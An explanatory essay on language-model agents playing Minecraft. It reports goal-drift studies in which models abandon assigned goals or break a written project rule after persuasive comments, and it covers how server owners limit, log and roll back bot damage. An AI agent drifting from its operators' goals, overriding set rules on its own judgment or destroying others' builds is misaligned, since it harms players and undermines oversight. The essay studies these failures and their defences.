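Newer models do better under pressure. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the investment test with models from 2025, and all of them stuck to the goal almost perfectly for 30 rounds. But when the researchers gave them the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but still struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across the settings.

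This matters to anyone who replaces the model behind a bot halfway through a job. If the last ten actions are all about a castle, even a better model may keep building the castle. Clearing the history before the switch would be safer, as long as the new model gets an accurate list of what is already built. The result also supports Andrzejewski's decision to give his checker no memory.

Coding agents have a problem closer to his boundary, because they work under written rules. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three models a rule in a project file and then 12 programming tasks. Comments in the code opposed the rule. In one test, GPT-5 mini was told to skip a repeated security check for speed, while the comments favoured security. It followed the rule at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking it in every run. When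 the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, it hardly drifted from the rule.

So a model may be more likely to cross a boundary when it has a seemingly good reason. A diamond agent might stay inside its region for hours, then leave because it read a message that lava was spreading towards a neighbouring village. Stopping the lava could be the right thing to do, but the message could be false.

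Saebo and colleagues detected violations by searching the code for fixed patterns, and found this more reliable than asking another model to judge. They had designed each rule so that a pattern search could detect whether it was broken. Their result favours a check in code over a second Haiku, at least for rules as simple as theirs.

### Does any of this carry over from a game?

Andrzejewski argues that developers should try agents in simulations before trusting them with patients, money or cars. Minecraft is useful for this because mistakes there do little harm, anyone can repeat the experiment, and a gold castle in the middle of a diamond block is easier to spot than a bad line in a long log.

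Commands are the closest connection to other work. Outside the game too, an agent writes a line of text and a harness runs it with whatever powers the account has. A file command with a wildcard can delete far more than the intended folder, for much the same reason that `@e` reaches Anna's kitchen. The same model may run both commands. Later studies also found drift in share trading and programming, so it isn't limited to Minecraft.

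But models are trained on a great deal of text about Minecraft, which describes it as a game and shows how people play it. Players with unlimited blocks often build castles. A model in the role of a creative god may have imitated them, and it would have no similar pattern to follow when working with a hospital's records. It may also have learned that people forgive behaviour in a game that they wouldn't accept elsewhere.

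The harness was also unusual. It gave the model enormous power to act, but almost no means of seeing the result and a memory of only ten actions. An agent with better information might not drift in the same way. The Gemini team, which kept lasting notes, was still pursuing the dragon after 27 hours.

Results can differ even between two text-only simulations. Menon and colleagues repeated their tests in an imaginary emergency department, where the model had to put insured patients first while messages and deaths pressed it to treat the sickest first. Most models that inherited a drifting record recovered far better there than in the investment firm. The researchers suspect that sorting a queue is an easier task, but they also mention the length of the runs and the models' own values as possible reasons. If results change that much between an investment firm and an emergency department, a hospital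 can't use a success rate from Minecraft to predict how often its agent will fail.

A failure in the game is more useful than a success. The failure at the castle is a reason to test whether a hospital's agent also strays after a few dozen actions, using the tools and records it would have on the job. That test would still be needed after a success like filling five regions with diamond. The game results are relevant even if the model knows it's in a game, because a model that mistakes a real setting for a test, as Claude did in the incidents Anthropic investigated, may behave as it would in a test world.

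## How server owners limit, detect and undo damage by bots

Bots caused trouble on Minecraft servers long before language models could play. The largest documented case comes from 2b2t, a public server with almost no rules, where a group called Nerds Inc. used scripted bots to spy on other players from 2018 to 2021. Kotaku's *Minecraft’s 'Worst' Server Was Exploited So Hard, Griefers Could See The Future* reports that the group tracked 300,000 players, found 15,000 bases and stole more than 200 million items.

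The group had found a flaw in the server software that revealed which parts of the world had players in them, and it used bots to collect this information. According to PC Gamer's *Minecraft's most anarchic server brought to its knees by griefers*, the bots worked in shifts so that one was always online, watched the main routes and noted where each traveller spent time. People then went to those places and robbed them.

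The spying bots didn't need to break anything, so a search for accounts that had destroyed buildings could have missed them. A player called 0NEB noticed four accounts that never logged off and worked out what they were for, but other players laughed at him.

Small private servers have a different problem. Griefers can find them with scanners, programs that search the internet for Minecraft servers. The personal blog post *scanning ip ranges* describes finding about 10,000 servers this way and visiting around 200. Most belonged to groups of friends, and only a few had proper permissions. In *A Server is organsing raids on minecraft servers*, a thread on Discord's support site, two players report that a group called the Fifth Column griefed their small servers. One says the group uses a program to find servers without an allow-list. Neither describes how the group did the damage, so people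 may have done it all by hand after the program found the servers.

Bots can also make a server unusable by flooding it. In *Minecraft Server Scanning Inc*, a programmer known as mat mentions that someone filled a shared server with bots to keep other players out. Other floods consist only of network traffic, with no game characters. Microsoft has tracked a botnet (a network of infected computers and other devices) that launches such attacks on private Minecraft servers.

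Some of the bots on the server that mat describes were useful. Mat wrote one with Mineflayer that farmed potatoes day and night and produced millions of them. This would be cheating on a server where players sell crops to one another, but here the players had built the farm for that purpose. Another bot, run by a friend of mat's, stood near the spawn point so that the players would know who was responsible if anyone griefed the area.

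Nobody seems to have published a well-documented case of a bot planned by a language model damaging a public Minecraft server. The players whose windows Sonnet broke had brought the bot in themselves, and the 50 agents that cut down a forest were in a world with no other players. Such damage may be rare, since few people run these bots on public servers, or moderators may not recognise that a language model was behind it.

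### What the rules cover

Mojang's *Minecraft End(er)-User License Agreement (“EULA”)* has no rule on bots. It allows people to add tools and modifications to the Java Edition, and its request about griefing is mild: "we’d appreciate it if you didn’t use Mods for griefing". Mojang can ban players who break its community standards, which cover behaviour including harassment, fraud and hate speech. The Microsoft Services Agreement also applies, so Microsoft may still prohibit some bots.

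Minecraft's usage guidelines don't mention bots either. They do require servers to admit only people with a paid copy of the game, so someone who wants a bot to play under its own name will probably need to buy a second copy.

Mojang sometimes puts pressure on independent servers. GamesRadar's *15 years later, infamous Minecraft anarchy servers strengthen chat moderation* (2026) reports that in late 2025 Mojang pushed MinecraftOnline and 2b2t to moderate chat and remove hateful content, and warned MinecraftOnline that it could block the server. These demands weren't about bots or destroyed houses. The Fifth Column (2023) complained in a public statement that Mojang had permanently banned some of its members for abusive language, which the group denies using. The group has an interest in disputing the bans, so its statement isn't strong evidence of why Mojang banned them.

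Server owners set the most important rules for bots. Hypixel, one of the largest public servers, forbids nearly all bots. Its *Allowed Modifications* bans "anything which automates any player gameplay action", whether through a mod, other software or hardware. The ban covers both programs that speed up mouse clicks and language models that plan a whole house.

The rule on another network, PikaNetwork, is less clear. Its *Allowed and Disallowed Modifications* defines an automation as a bot, script or any other means of producing automated behaviour. It bans mods that automate anything except chat, but permits bot accounts that cause no trouble, such as spam or lag. This probably allows a bot that stands still and greets people but not one that digs, so the owner of a digging bot would be wise to ask first.

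In some rules, "AI" refers to older kinds of automation. TheProSMP's *Modded Rules* ban "AI-powered bots like Baritone", although Baritone is a scripted pathfinder that doesn't use a language model. None of these servers has a separate category for model-planned bots. A server that bans all automation doesn't need one, but a server that allows some bots might, because its staff can read a potato-farming script and know that it won't open chests, but can't check a model-planned bot this way.

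The staff of Libera.Chat, a network of text chat rooms popular with open-source projects, assume that a language model may at some point take any action its harness allows. The same rule would suit a Minecraft server, where the owner would judge a bot by its list of tools. If a bot had a command for taking items from chests, the owner would assume the bot might use it, even if assured that the model was polite.

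Libera.Chat's policies also require bots to have permission from a channel's operators before they join it. People kept connecting agents anyway, and emails from several of the agents' owners suggested that they thought the rules didn't apply to them. According to the network's *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026), staff decided against naming the offending programs in the policy because they believe that agents and their owners tend to assume they are exempt if they aren't on a list of examples. A Minecraft rule that mentioned only Baritone could have the same weakness.

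### Allow-lists and ordinary accounts

An allow-list, or whitelist, keeps out strangers and their bots if the server also checks that players own the accounts they use. *Why did "matscan" join my Minecraft server?* (mat, 2023) describes a bot that joins poorly protected servers to warn their owners. It first tries the name Herobrine, a ghost from Minecraft folklore. If that works on a server without account checks, the owner can see that anyone could log in under any name, including one on the allow-list.

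The list doesn't keep out a friend's bot. If Anna's friend Ben is on it and lets a bot use his account, the server admits the bot as Ben. A public server can't rely on a short list of friends, since its owner wants strangers to join. A list also doesn't stop a flood of traffic, which can overwhelm the connection before the server has checked anyone's name. Hosting companies can help with lesser nuisances such as scanners, which can fill an owner's console with connection attempts. According to WinterNode's *Minecraft Server Bot Scanners*, the company blocks scanners' known addresses.

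Once a bot has joined a server, the most effective limit is to give it an ordinary account with no operator commands. Without commands such as `/fill`, which can replace 32,768 blocks at once, the bot has to break blocks one at a time, with a tool that wears out. The Minecraft Wiki publishes breaking times, which give an upper limit on how much a bot can destroy in a given time.

| | Seconds per block | Blocks per hour, nonstop | Blocks per hour, digging 40% of the time | Nonstop time to match one `/fill` |
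|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Oak planks, by hand** | 3 | 1,200 | 480 | 27.3 hours |
| **Cobblestone, iron pickaxe** | 0.5 | 7,200 | 2,880 | 4.6 hours |
| **Glass, any tool** | 0.45 | 8,000 | 3,200 | 4.1 hours |

The 40% column is based on the share of the dragon run during which each Gemini player had a program running. Even that overestimates digging time, because a bot also has to walk between blocks. An iron pickaxe lasts 250 blocks, so an hour of nonstop digging through cobblestone would take 29 pickaxes.

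In its default mode, `/fill` also deletes a chest and everything inside, while breaking the chest by hand spills its items on the ground, where the owner may be able to pick them up in time.

A bot with an ordinary account can still destroy somebody's home. With one iron pickaxe, it can break 250 blocks of cobblestone in just over two minutes, and a small cottage may not contain many more.

### Land claims and limits

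A land claim marks an area as belonging to a player. Typically, the owner selects two corners, and the server then refuses block changes there from anyone the owner hasn't approved. The claim records who owns a wall, which Minecraft's own block data doesn't. It also works without the bot's cooperation, as would the boundary that Andrzejewski could have enforced in code. If a bot's pathfinder plans a route through Anna's kitchen, the server still stops the bot from breaking the wall.

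A claim protects only the land inside it. A new player may not know how to make one, and the road or the forest that everyone uses may be unclaimed. A claim around a house could leave out the garden. If Anna has approved Ben's account so that he can help her build, a bot using his account can take her house apart.

Protection software can also fail. Lost Shard's *Rules* forbid players from griefing a normally protected area even when the plot system stops working. People can follow that rule because they can usually tell that a house belongs to someone. A bot that relies on the server to reject bad actions might treat a successful dig as permission.

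A rate limit stops an account that breaks too many blocks in a short time. It could stop an hour of uncontrolled digging, but it would have to be very strict to protect a cottage. Digging a basement 10 blocks long, 10 wide and 5 deep removes 500 blocks, twice as many as the cottage wall contains, so a limit that allows the basement also allows a bot to demolish the cottage.

Daily limits are better suited to bots because bots don't sleep. At 2,880 blocks an hour, a bot could break 69,120 in a day, far more than most people would. A limit of 10,000 would stop it after about three and a half hours. This would help protect a mountain, but the bot could destroy a house before reaching the limit.

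Limits on each account also fail against a group like Y Combinator's colony, whose agents may have cut down only a few trees each. A server could cap the total number of logs that players remove near the spawn point, but once the agents reached the cap, newcomers couldn't cut down trees there either.

### Block logs and rollback

Mat also recommends CoreProtect, a plugin that records which account changed each block and when. A moderator can use it to look up who broke a wall, then undo that account's changes within a chosen area and period, which is called a rollback. If a bot removes 40 planks from Anna's house at 5:30 and the moderator finds out at 6:00, the moderator can restore them a minute later without affecting anyone else's work.

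The log records which account made each change, which isn't always enough to identify a bot. If Ben builds a barn in the morning and his bot damages the village in the afternoon under the same account, a careless rollback could remove the barn too. This is a good reason to give the bot its own account, even though that means buying another copy of the game. A moderator can then undo a day of the bot's work without touching Ben's.

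The bot's owner may have records of the programs it ran, which could help explain why an accident happened. Moderators would have to decide how far to trust them, because Ben could edit or falsify a text file on his own computer. Hypixel doesn't accept evidence from mods that record gameplay for the same reason. The server's own log is better evidence of what happened to the wall.

Restoring the blocks doesn't always return people's belongings. Some plugins also record what players take from chests, but the items may have changed hands since. Suppose a bot takes 20 diamonds from Anna's chest, and Ben gets them and trades them to a third player for a horse. If the moderator puts 20 diamonds back in the chest, the server has 20 more diamonds than before the theft. If the moderator takes them from the third player instead, that player loses the diamonds despite having done nothing wrong.

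A late rollback can cause new damage. If Anna has already repaired the hole with stone and put a bookshelf against it, restoring the old planks could remove some of her repair, so the moderator should ask her first. By then, she may also have stopped trusting Ben or decided that building on this server isn't worth the effort.

Stolen information is even harder to deal with. The operators of 2b2t stopped the spying in July 2021, but the griefers still had the coordinates of thousands of bases, according to Windows Central's *How the 2B2T Minecraft server was almost toppled by an exploit*. They could leak these at any time, so the only remedy for the players who lived there was to move.

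### Backups

A backup is a copy of the world from an earlier time. The owner can restore it when the block log is missing, or when a command has damaged too much to repair piece by piece. According to Mojang's licence, some versions let the owner of a Realm download a backup.

Restoring a backup normally erases everything players have done since it was made. Suppose ten people have been playing since noon. A bot starts digging through a cobblestone castle just after 5:30 p.m., and someone disconnects it at 5:50. With iron pickaxes and no pauses, it could break 2,400 blocks in those 20 minutes. Because the owner has no block log, they have to restore the whole world.

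| Backup schedule | Last copy without damage | Play lost per person | Play lost by all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Every six hours** | 12:00 | 5 hours 50 minutes | 58 hours 20 minutes |
| **Every hour** | 5:00 | 50 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| **Every 15 minutes** | 5:30 | 20 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |

If the server is backed up every six hours, restoring the castle from a backup would probably lose the group more time than rebuilding it would take. They could place its 2,400 blocks in 40 minutes at one per second, if they still have the stone and remember what the castle looked like.

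The owner in the last row has a newer copy, from 5:45, but up to 1,800 blocks are already missing from it. For the same reason, frequent backups are little help if the owner deletes them quickly. If the owner keeps only a day's worth and Anna comes back from a week's holiday to find her house gone, every copy will be missing the house. It makes sense to keep a few older copies too, on a different computer from the bot in case its model-written code gets out of its sandbox.

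An owner can sometimes restore only the damaged part of a world from a backup, because Minecraft saves the world in files that each cover a square of 512 by 512 blocks. Players who were building elsewhere then keep their work. But the game stores players' inventories in other files, so someone who took diamonds out of a chest after the backup was made could end up with the diamonds in both their inventory and the restored chest.

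### Other people's consent, chat and children

Players may object to a bot even if it breaks nothing, but only if they know it's there. Most people would recognise a bot from a clear name such as "BensBot". Libera.Chat's staff are considering a stronger measure, in which software automatically marks each message from a bot. At their July meeting, they leaned towards requiring this for bots that send text from language models, but put off the decision until January 2027.

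Mat's warning bot discloses what it is. It posts messages for the server's admins, and mat's page explains why it joined, which address it uses and how to contact its creator. However, it doesn't ask before joining. Many owners are probably glad of the warning, but a bot should both disclose what it is and get consent before it moves into a village.

404 Media's *Anthropic Exec Forces AI Chatbot on Gay Discord Community, Members Flee* reports that members of a Discord community for gay gamers voted to keep Anthropic's Claude in its own channel. Jason Clinton, a moderator there and an executive at Anthropic, overrode the vote. People on Discord can avoid a chatbot if it stays in one channel, but a Minecraft world has no such channels, and a bot that wanders can approach any player. The nearest equivalent would be to keep the bot in a particular area, or in a separate world that people can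 choose to visit.

Bots can also send players' chat outside the game. Unless a bot's model runs on its owner's computer, the players' names and messages in the prompt go to a company. Other players may not know this, and they can't easily look up how long the company keeps the text because they don't know which model the bot uses. Scripted bots can share chat too, as the potato bot did when it copied the server's conversations into a Discord channel so that people there could talk to the players.

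The bot's owner can reduce how much personal information reaches the model by sending it only messages that address the bot, and by replacing players' names with labels such as "player 3". Neither step makes the text anonymous if someone types a real name or a phone number. Minecraft's guidelines require servers that make money to state that they are responsible for protecting users' data, so the owner of such a server should find out where a visiting bot sends the chat before letting it in.

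Many of the people typing are children. The writer who visited 200 scanned servers met a 14-year-old who asked for an autograph. According to eSafety, under-18s in Australia and most other regions need a child account, on which multiplayer is off until a parent turns it on. The Welsh education site Hwb advises that children can avoid interacting with strangers by playing only alone or with trusted friends on a private server.

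That advice works less well when a bot is present. A parent who allows a child to play with six school friends probably hasn't considered that one of them might bring a language model, which could say things none of the children wrote and send their conversation to a company. Trusting the friend doesn't remove either risk. Whoever runs the bot should ask the parents as well as the children, and privacy laws in many places set extra conditions for handling children's data. If a parent says no, the bot should stay out of that world, because the child can't take part in the chat without being around the bot.

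### Rob Burke's build bot

In *Minecraft Build Bot*, Burke describes a day of making enormous structures with help from Claude. He wanted a bot that could help his son and some friends build in the Realm they share. The bot made rainbow-coloured knots, trees 200 blocks tall and a crashed spaceship from *Transformers*.

He ran it in a local test world because the children's Realm strictly forbids `/setblock`, the command that places a block directly. He jokes that his son would disown him for using it, because the Realm would no longer be a "natural" survival world. The children cared about how things got into their world, so using the command to add a tree to an empty field would have spoiled it for them. Counting broken blocks would not have revealed this problem, because adding the tree would not have broken any.

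Burke used a test world to try out the bot without making the other players put up with the results. He could also show them a finished spaceship, which is easier to judge than a description, and let them decide whether they wanted one.

Burke next plans to make an agent that gathers its own materials, so that it can build in the Realm without breaking the ban on `/setblock`. The agent would have to cut down many trees for wood. Even a bare trunk 200 blocks high and one block thick takes 200 logs, or about 40 ordinary trees with five logs each, and Burke's trees need more because they have branches and thick roots. Before the agent starts, he could ask the children which forest it may cut down.
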